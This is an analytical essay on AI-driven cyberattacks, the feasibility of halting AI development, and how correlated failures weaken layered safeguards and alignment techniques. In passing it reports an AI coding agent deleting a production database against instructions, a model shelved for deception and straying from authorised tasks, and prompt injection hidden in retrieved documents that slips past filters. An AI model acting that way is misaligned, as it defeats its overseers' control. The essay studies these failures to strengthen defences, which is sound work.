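There is better evidence for AI's contribution to cyberattacks than for its contribution to disinformation. Several independent investigators have caught attackers using AI, recovered their tools and described what those tools did to real victims. In August 2026, according to Information Age, attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print-management software PaperCut, draw up lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations. It is not known how many of those organisations would have been attacked without AI. Experiments on disinformation show convincingly that AI can change people's minds, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed many outside the laboratory. A defender with a limited budget therefore has better reason to spend on cyber defence now, and to measure the effects of AI disinformation better before spending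 on defences against it.

AI could make cyberattacks more numerous and faster. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the move from simple prompting to frameworks of many cooperating agents. Some of these frameworks, such as CAIRN and PentAGI, are open source, and Google has already seen attackers use them against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. The skill needed to use such a framework keeps falling. If an exploit follows a patch within days, organisations that install updates once a month will be exposed for most of that month. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix their own flaws first, so damage need not grow as much as attacks do.

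Disinformation is more likely to grow by reaching people in new ways than by being better written. The warning signs would be influence operations that hold conversations instead of posting articles, or AI assistants whose answers shift in favour of whoever pays for them or supplies their data. Companies have already begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations, and political campaigns could use the same channel.

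More capable models would probably speed up both kinds of growth, but neither depends on them. The operators of exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models they could run on their own machines, and propagandists can use small, specially tuned ones.

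## Deciding whether halting AI development is feasible

If more capable models would make cyberattacks and disinformation grow faster, one response is to stop building them. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of halt, though people who favour layered defences often dismiss halting as impossible and treat layers as the remaining option. The word "halt" tends to be used for four different measures.

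| Measure | Who has to act | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All developers everywhere, and so the governments that could make them comply | Development of more capable models | Use of existing models |
| Pause | One developer or several | Training or release, for a limited time | Work at other developers, and often research at the same one |
| Government block on a release | One government with power over the developer | Sale or use of a particular model | Training, research and rival models |
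| Limit on computing power | Governments, or developers by agreement | Training or research above a set amount of computing | Smaller projects and the search for more efficient methods |

These measures differ so much in difficulty that evidence about one is weak evidence about another. If a company gives up a pause because its rivals carry on, that suggests a company is at a disadvantage if it pauses alone, but a halt could still work because it would bind the rivals too. Similarly, a government may be able to take a model off the market for a few weeks but not to stop the research behind the next one.

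### What the assessments say about a halt

The *Preliminary Report* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not say whether a halt is feasible, and its main text does not use the words "pause", "halt" or "moratorium". It does describe the pressure that makes stopping hard, warning of a "race to the bottom" between competing companies and countries, and says that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce the danger. The report also calls AI verification an "open challenge", but by this it means checking that an AI system works as intended, not that a country keeps its promises.

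The International Report takes no side on a halt either, but it covers a related idea, the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises to take a certain step, such as adding safeguards or stopping, if a model reaches a dangerous capability. The report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

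When the panel's co-chairs presented their findings at a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, nobody asked about halting AI development. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera English came closest, asking why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Maria Ressa added that prescriptions would come the following week, when governments were to meet in Geneva. An AFP journalist objected that climate scientists had once only described their problem, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts.

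Co-chair Ressa observed that developers hold back their most powerful systems according to thresholds they set themselves, so restraint depends on their goodwill. Her co-chair, Bengio, advised decision-makers to choose policies that work whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, because nobody knows which will happen.

Anyone who cites the panel for the claim that a halt is infeasible is therefore attributing to it a claim it did not make. If anything, Bengio's personal position suggests the opposite. In October 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. But he signed as an individual, and neither assessment adopts that view.

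### The case that a halt is infeasible

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against halting AI development in an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

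Amodei's points about benefits and safety are reasons not to want a halt, but they don't bear on whether one could work. His point about authoritarian states is relevant to feasibility, but it assumes that those states would continue developing AI. That is a serious objection to a pause by American companies, but a worldwide halt would require those states to stop too. To rule out a worldwide halt, Amodei would also have to argue that no agreement with them could hold.

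There are good reasons to doubt that AI development could be halted. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a developer that stopped for a year would probably lose the lead, and someone else would still build the more capable model. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did.

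The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Investors put in these sums expecting growth, and a halt of unknown length would cost them a great deal.

Developers in China, France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have released open-weight models, which they cannot recall. People who have downloaded these models could keep refining them in private during a halt. This limits what a halt could achieve more than it shows that a halt is impossible, because an agreement could leave today's models in circulation and still prevent the training of much stronger ones.

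Cheating on a halt to AI development would be hard to detect. A training run needs chips, electricity and software, all of which have innocent uses, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives. Arms control without inspection has a discouraging record. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. A government that suspected a rival of secretly developing AI would be tempted to start its own secret project.

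In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that monitoring the data centres where companies train models becomes less practical as training gets cheaper and more people can afford it. Anson Ho and colleagues had measured part of this trend in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

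Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ today. The computation needed would have to fall by a factor of 100 to fit under the limit, which takes between six and seven halvings. At eight months per halving, that is about four and a half years, though the estimated range of halving times gives anywhere from a little under three years to nearly eight. A fixed limit therefore becomes less effective over time, and the treaty's members would have to keep lowering it, which would restrict more and more ordinary work.

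### The case that a halt is feasible

Supporters of a halt point out that AI development is concentrated in a few organisations and places. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, so an agreement between their governments would cover about 90% of that computing power.

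The supply of new chips is more concentrated still. The panel lists three steps at which a single company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. Governments that could see those companies' order books would know where most new AI chips went. Nuclear arms inspectors have long relied on a similar bottleneck, because enriching uranium takes rare equipment and large plants.

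Large training runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer with 100,000 of them needs about a month for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the site draws well over 100 megawatts. The electricity company would notice that much power use, and the site would be visible in satellite images.

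The 90% figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts only supercomputers that researchers know about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the underlying study, estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The shares may still be roughly right, but inspectors would have to find the other 80 to 90% before they could supervise it. Chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones, and China is building its own chip industry partly to avoid depending on the three suppliers.

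The *Statement on Superintelligence*, often cited in support of a halt, does little to show whether one is feasible. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, which suggests that a ban could win support across political camps. But the statement does not explain how anyone would enforce the ban, which would still allow work on AI that falls short of superintelligence.

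### How a halt might be verified

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, proposed a mechanism for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it to a place that inspectors could monitor.

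The declaration threshold is very low, at 16 chips, so that someone who stays just below it can break the training limit only very slowly. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, although linking several undeclared clusters would shorten that time.

The draft addresses two of the objections above. It sets a separate, lower limit on training after the initial run, which matters because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from that stage. It also restricts research into more efficient methods, which should slow the eight-month halving. This restriction is probably the hardest to enforce, since it means policing what researchers write and discuss. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

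*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways of checking what AI chips do. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Together they provide defence-in-depth against cheating, because a government that defeats the chips' own security still has to deceive the monitoring devices and keep its engineers quiet. However, much of the technology needs further development, and the study considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so it is less reassuring for a treaty that has to detect 17 chips.

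Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down by stretching out research, forcing laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power over more companies and countries. The last two aims may conflict, because each additional country with its own frontier laboratory is another place to inspect, which would make an agreement harder to check.

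OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that this would be good but weaker than other schemes. A developer could manipulate the score, for example by training a very capable model that handles one letter of the alphabet badly. Pachocki acknowledges other problems, including that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect progress made after the initial training.

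### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about motives. If two rivals would each stop once they were sure the other had stopped, reliable inspection would be enough. If each would rather continue in secret while the other stops, inspectors can only report the cheating, and somebody must also be able to punish it.

Some evidence from American developers supports the more hopeful description. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety among the signatories and notes that Anthropic endorsed the letter. Signing a letter is easy, and the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. Still, people who just wanted to win the race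 would have had no reason to ask for that.

Much less is known about whether a halt is feasible between the United States and China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Amodei, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

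Amodei and Lifland both accept that a long American pause without China would forfeit the lead, but they disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. American companies lead by 6 to 12 months. If the safety work takes less time than that, the United States can slow down alone and still finish first. Amodei appears to assume something like this, since he writes little about international coordination in his essay. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case no plausible lead is long enough and only an international agreement could provide the time. Nobody can measure how long the work will take, and confident verdicts on whether a halt is needed or possible usually depend on an unstated guess about it.

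Amodei answers the objection that slowing down means losing to China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers, and he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten control of advanced chips (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Tighter control would lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for caution. But it could also make an agreement less likely, because China has little reason to accept inspectors from a country that is trying to cut off its chip supply. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will come but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

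Timing also makes a halt harder. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a halt is urgent, but governments would have to negotiate it faster than any comparable treaty. Others think a halt now would come too early to last. One argument in Patel's recorded debate is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

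On present evidence, a verified limit on very large training runs looks technically possible within a few years, while a complete halt that also covers research and small clusters looks much harder. The political obstacle is greater than the technical ones in either case, but it depends on what governments want, which could change after a serious accident.

### What the stops of 2026 achieved

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, part of its safety policy since 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The organisers of a critical statement in November cited the change as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The episode supports the argument from rivalry, but only for a developer acting alone. A company's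 promise to pause is weak protection if the company can withdraw it, especially when keeping it would be expensive.

The US government then showed how quickly it could act. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. At the UN briefing that day, Elizondo cited the case as proof that the question of who checks new models was no longer theoretical. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order as part of what amounts to a licensing system, although the government's official framework is voluntary.

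The June order makes it more credible that Washington could impose a slowdown if it chose. The AI Futures Project has argued that the government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, and that the system would take little time to set up. But the June order withdrew products from customers, which is easy to observe, whereas enforcing a ban on training would require officials to know what is running inside a company's data centres. The order also hindered defenders, since any organisation that used either of the withdrawn models to search its own software for flaws had to do without it for almost three weeks.

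OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer can evidently hold back a finished model at some commercial cost, which is a valuable safeguard, but this decision delayed OpenAI's product line by about a month.

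Amodei's November essay announced the most deliberate of these stops, which no incident had prompted. Anthropic had delayed the initial training, or pretraining, of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. By early December, no rival was reported to have matched the delay.

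Along with the announcement, Amodei asked for rules that would bind everyone, including a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February, but a law would apply to its competitors too. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

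### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay to the start of one training run "very substantial". Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the time that Anthropic waits. They suspect that the true figure is slightly higher. Both descriptions can be right, because a long delay to one training run may barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

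Most of the difference comes from the research that continues while the training run waits. Anthropic's researchers keep improving methods and data, with help from existing AI models. When the run begins in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November, so the company recovers much of the lost time. If all research had also stopped at every leading developer, the postponement would have been much closer to six weeks.

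Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new, much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days with each frontier model, and Amodei suggests the law should begin with 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once, while research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
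| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

A two-week waiting period delays AI development several times longer than Anthropic's six-week postponement of training. It slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research, and does so with each new model, whereas the postponement happens once. These results depend on how much the forecasters expect AI to accelerate research, and the forecasters describe each median as the middle of a wide distribution. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland favours a much longer stop, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. The ranking of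 the measures is more trustworthy because it follows from what each one interrupts.

A delay can also have benefits beyond postponement. If six weeks of security work prevents a rival or a criminal group from stealing the new model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days, because a stolen model, like an open-weight one, cannot be recalled.

### Whether layers follow from the failure of a halt

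Society needs layered defences whether or not a halt to AI development is feasible, although the usual argument for them assumes that it is not. If every government agreed to a halt tomorrow, existing models would remain in use. The operators of exploit_agent would keep their automated attack system, and propagandists would keep the small models that they can tune for persuasion. Attackers would also continue learning to get more out of the same models.

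Even if AI development cannot be halted, it does not follow that layered defences are sufficient. That can only be judged from evidence about the layers themselves, which might be too weak for future systems. Qinghua Lu of the UN panel has warned that layered safeguards may not be enough for more capable agents.

If anything, defence-in-depth is harder if AI development cannot be halted. Under a halt, the threat would grow slowly as attackers learned to use familiar models, and each improvement in defence would keep much of its value. Without a halt, defenders have to improve at least as fast as the models just to maintain the same level of protection. Someone who is sure a halt is infeasible should therefore want a larger defence budget than someone who expects one, and should worry more about layers that take ten years to build.

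A short delay and layered defences work well together, so the inference is also wrong to present them as alternatives. A delay helps defenders who can use the time to fix weaknesses. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to selected organisations, Mozilla used advanced models to fix 423 security flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. At that rate, defenders with a few weeks' head start over attackers could fix hundreds of flaws. Amodei's essay also links delay to defence, as it describes withholding new frontier models from general release until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. This is a better rule than pausing until a fixed date, because the pause lasts until a layer of defence is ready.

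A sounder argument for layered defences starts from Bengio's advice to choose policies that work in several possible futures. Basic precautions such as tested backups are worth having in all of them, though they may not be enough if progress accelerates. A halt might be justified in that case, but if progress stalls, it would have required large sacrifices and prevented little. Layered defences are therefore the safer first investment while the pace of progress is uncertain, whatever agreements China would sign.

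Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, reach a similar position by a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their case does not depend on a halt being impossible, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research.

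If their premise is right and organisations change slowly, hospitals, water companies and election offices will be among the slowest, because they have old equipment, procurement rules and little money to spare. A criminal group with six members and a downloaded model has none of those obstacles. The slowness that gives society time to adapt to AI in general may therefore leave its most exposed institutions behind their attackers, which is a strong reason to start building resilience before the argument about halting is settled.

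## Calculating how much protection several layers give

Anyone building defences now has to decide how many layers to build, and which ones. The protection from several layers depends heavily on how often they fail on the same attack, so knowing how often each layer fails is not enough to make this decision. The worked example in this section uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works, and its results should not be read as estimates of how well any real safeguard performs.

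### Layers that fail independently

Suppose a company puts three safeguards around an AI model, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first safeguard lets through 100. If the second and third each miss 10% of the requests that reach them, 10 get past the second and one gets past the third. The chance of a harmful request passing all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

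If layer *i* misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, all *n* layers miss it with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. The second number in the product should strictly be the share that the second layer misses *among the attacks that the first has missed*, but testers usually measure each layer on all attacks. The two figures are equal only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure gives no information about whether the next will fail.

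*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies the rule to an insurance company's chatbot, also with made-up miss rates. When a user directly tries to override the chatbot's instructions, the model misses 40% of attempts, a filter on requests misses 30% and a filter on answers misses 50%, so 6% of attempts get past all three. But if an attacker hides the instructions in a document that the chatbot retrieves, the request filter rarely detects them, and 42% get past the same three layers. None of the three stops a user from retrieving another customer's file, which requires checking access rights on each document. A layer that cannot detect an attack leaves its chance of success unchanged, so defenders have to calculate the protection separately for each kind of attack.

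### Layers that share a weakness

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share, such as poor performance in a particular language. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 20 pass every layer because of that weakness. Each safeguard also misses 80 requests for reasons of its own, and the chance that a request gets past all three for such separate reasons is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. In total, about 2.05% of harmful requests get through (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08³), roughly twenty times the figure for independent layers.

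Reliability engineers call this a common-cause model and call the shared fraction (here 0.2) the beta factor. Each safeguard still catches 90% of harmful requests when tested alone. But the third catches only about 22% of the requests that reach it, because most requests that get past the first two exploit a weakness all three share.

The model also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

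| Change to the three safeguards | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve the misses that each safeguard makes for its own reasons | 2.01% |
| Halve the shared misses | 1.05% |

In this example, adding a fourth safeguard barely reduces the risk, while repairing half of the shared weakness nearly halves it. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for AI guardrails, includes a formal proof of the same limit, showing that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause.

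In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire measured how far real safeguards depart from the product rule. Yang used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Some of the safeguards were AI judges, language models used to allow or block each proposed action. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

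| Pair of safeguards | Each misses alone | Both miss, by the product rule | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. When the layers have equal miss rates, this number is the logarithm of their joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of a single layer's miss rate. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, the three hypothetical safeguards with a shared weakness to about 1.7, and the rules and the judge together to roughly two.

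These results favour combining different kinds of safeguard, but they do not show that fixed rules protect well. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and infrastructure, which they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The tests also did not include attackers trying to get round the safeguards. Yang concludes only that the main test found no correlation between rules and judges, not that they are independent.

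Yang also found that improving one safeguard may not improve the protection that all the layers give together. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through. A supplier could truthfully advertise the better miss rate to a customer who would gain no protection from it.

### Attackers who keep trying

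An attacker with a 0.1% chance of getting past all three independent safeguards can try repeatedly. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Defenders can respond by limiting the number of tries. Suppose each failed try carries a 5% chance that the company bans the account. On any one try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 and loses the account with probability 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is therefore 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%. With 50 accounts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once returns to about 63%, because each account lasts for about 20 tries, which again gives about 1,000 tries in total.

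Bans still help, because accounts take money and effort to set up. If the company raised the chance of a ban to 20%, the attacker would need about 200 accounts for the same 63% chance of success. An identity check that makes each account more expensive has a similar effect. Neither measure works on an open-weight model that people run themselves.

A shared weakness removes most of this protection. If each attempt has a 2.05% chance of success, an attacker has about a 30% chance of succeeding with one account before it is banned, and about a 65% chance with three accounts.

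Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who finds a method that works can repeat it and share it until the defender fixes the flaw. But some requests will fail no matter how many times the attacker sends them. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing the value of limiting attempts than for predicting how long a particular system will resist attack.

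### Where AI safeguards get shared weaknesses

A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, give it written rules and ask it to check its own answers, and then count three layers. Baracaldo (2026), a researcher at IBM, would count only one slice of the Swiss cheese, because all three measures depend on the same model. *From Alignment to Access Control* compares a language model to a doughnut whose hole stands for its errors and its openness to manipulation. Further training can shrink the hole, but no known method closes it.

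Baracaldo calls written instructions to a model "Pretty Please" policies, because nothing forces the model to follow them. In one incident, an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A permission system outside the model could have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided, so it would have been a separate layer.

A second model adds less protection if it learned from the same data as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software teams that use AI to write code, review it and attack it in search of flaws. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, which creates the danger of a monoculture, where one weakness affects every model. If the model that writes the code often produces a certain kind of flaw, the reviewing model may treat it as normal and the attacking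 model may not test for it.

Ghanem calls this a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three roles together. The nearest evidence comes from programs that different models wrote for the same task. In one study that Ghanem cites, such programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Combining five models by majority vote still improved reliability, but by less than half as much as a defender would have expected from the product rule, which assumes independence.

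Layers can also fail together because some attacks are hard for every defence to stop. In another invented example, one request in ten is hard, and each of three layers misses 91% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones. Each layer still misses 10% of requests overall, and the layers fail independently within each group. But about 75% of the hard requests (0.91³) get past all three layers, so about 7.5% of all requests get through.

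Ghanem traces this idea to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's 1985 work on software reliability, and gives the general formula for two layers. The joint miss rate is the product of the two average miss rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both layers tend to do badly on the same requests. In the example, the product is 1% and the covariance is about 7.3%, so the two layers together miss 8.3%.

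Difficulty seems to matter for real safeguards too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around two small language models from 2023. The difficulty of obtaining each harmful behaviour explained 71% of the association between six safeguards' failures on the less cautious model, and 34% on the more cautious one. The seventh safeguard blocked nearly everything, so it had too few failures to show much association. Correlated failures in two layers therefore do not prove that the layers share a design fault, although they help the attacker whatever their cause.

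More capable models may make the problem worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' errors grow more alike as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more similar errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this does not always offset the greater overlap in their errors. If each hypothetical safeguard missed 5% of requests instead of 10%, but all three shared half of those misses instead of a fifth, they would fail together on 2.5% of requests, more often than before.

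Using a second model from another company is a sensible precaution, but a different developer is only weak evidence that the two models are independent. Yang paired an OpenAI judge with one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, no better than two judges from the same company. Yang tested only five judges on one type of task, so the result does not contradict the broader finding that models from the same developer resemble each other more.

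Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers also make correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares 15 open-weight models and finds that the errors of detectors trained on their internal activity are at least as correlated as the errors in their answers. Two detectors agreed on a false claim less often than two models' answers did, because the detectors were more accurate.

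Some shared weaknesses come from how the layers are run, not from the models. A hospital's email filter, second login check and backups may use different technology, but if one administrator account can switch off all three, they amount to only one layer against a thief who obtains that account. When one organisation runs every layer, one mistaken assumption can affect how it sets up each of them, and one budget cut can weaken them all.

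*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes spreading safeguards across different organisations as well as different models and mechanisms. But Ghanem warns that separate organisations are not enough. Two firms with different staff, managers and budgets can meet the usual standard for independent verification even if both license the same AI model. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), it is still an open question whether the layers around today's AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

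### Alignment techniques that fail together

The same reasoning applies to alignment techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts with an extreme example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

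The two researchers then ask which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lower performance that comes with a technique.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
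- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing it.
- Models carry what they learned in alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 5 | 0 |
| Training on AI feedback | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
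| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification, in which people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems | 2 | 0 |

Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training can fail under the same six conditions, and training on human feedback under five of those six. All three are cheap and fit the way developers already build models, which is why they share so many weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques is very risky. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both clearly fail. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which companies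 may find too expensive.

A technique that often fails may be a higher research priority than a reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the existing safeguards. In the invented example, adding a fourth safeguard that missed half of all attacks but did not share the common weakness would cut the joint failure rate from 2.05% to about 1.03%. Adding one that missed only 10% but shared the weakness would cut it only to 2.00%.

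The two researchers based the comparison on reasoning, not experiments, and describe it as exploratory. Counting conditions also gives likely and remote failures the same weight. Some of the table's entries are doubtful. In the table, neither deception nor collusion is a weakness of iterated amplification, but according to the accompanying text, systems trained this way may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less attractive.

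Some of the techniques may also be impossible to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and alignment together, but developers now teach most abilities first and add alignment afterwards. Techniques that can't be applied to the same model can't serve as layers of protection for it, even if their weaknesses differ. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and other controls around a model, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently.

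### Objections to layering

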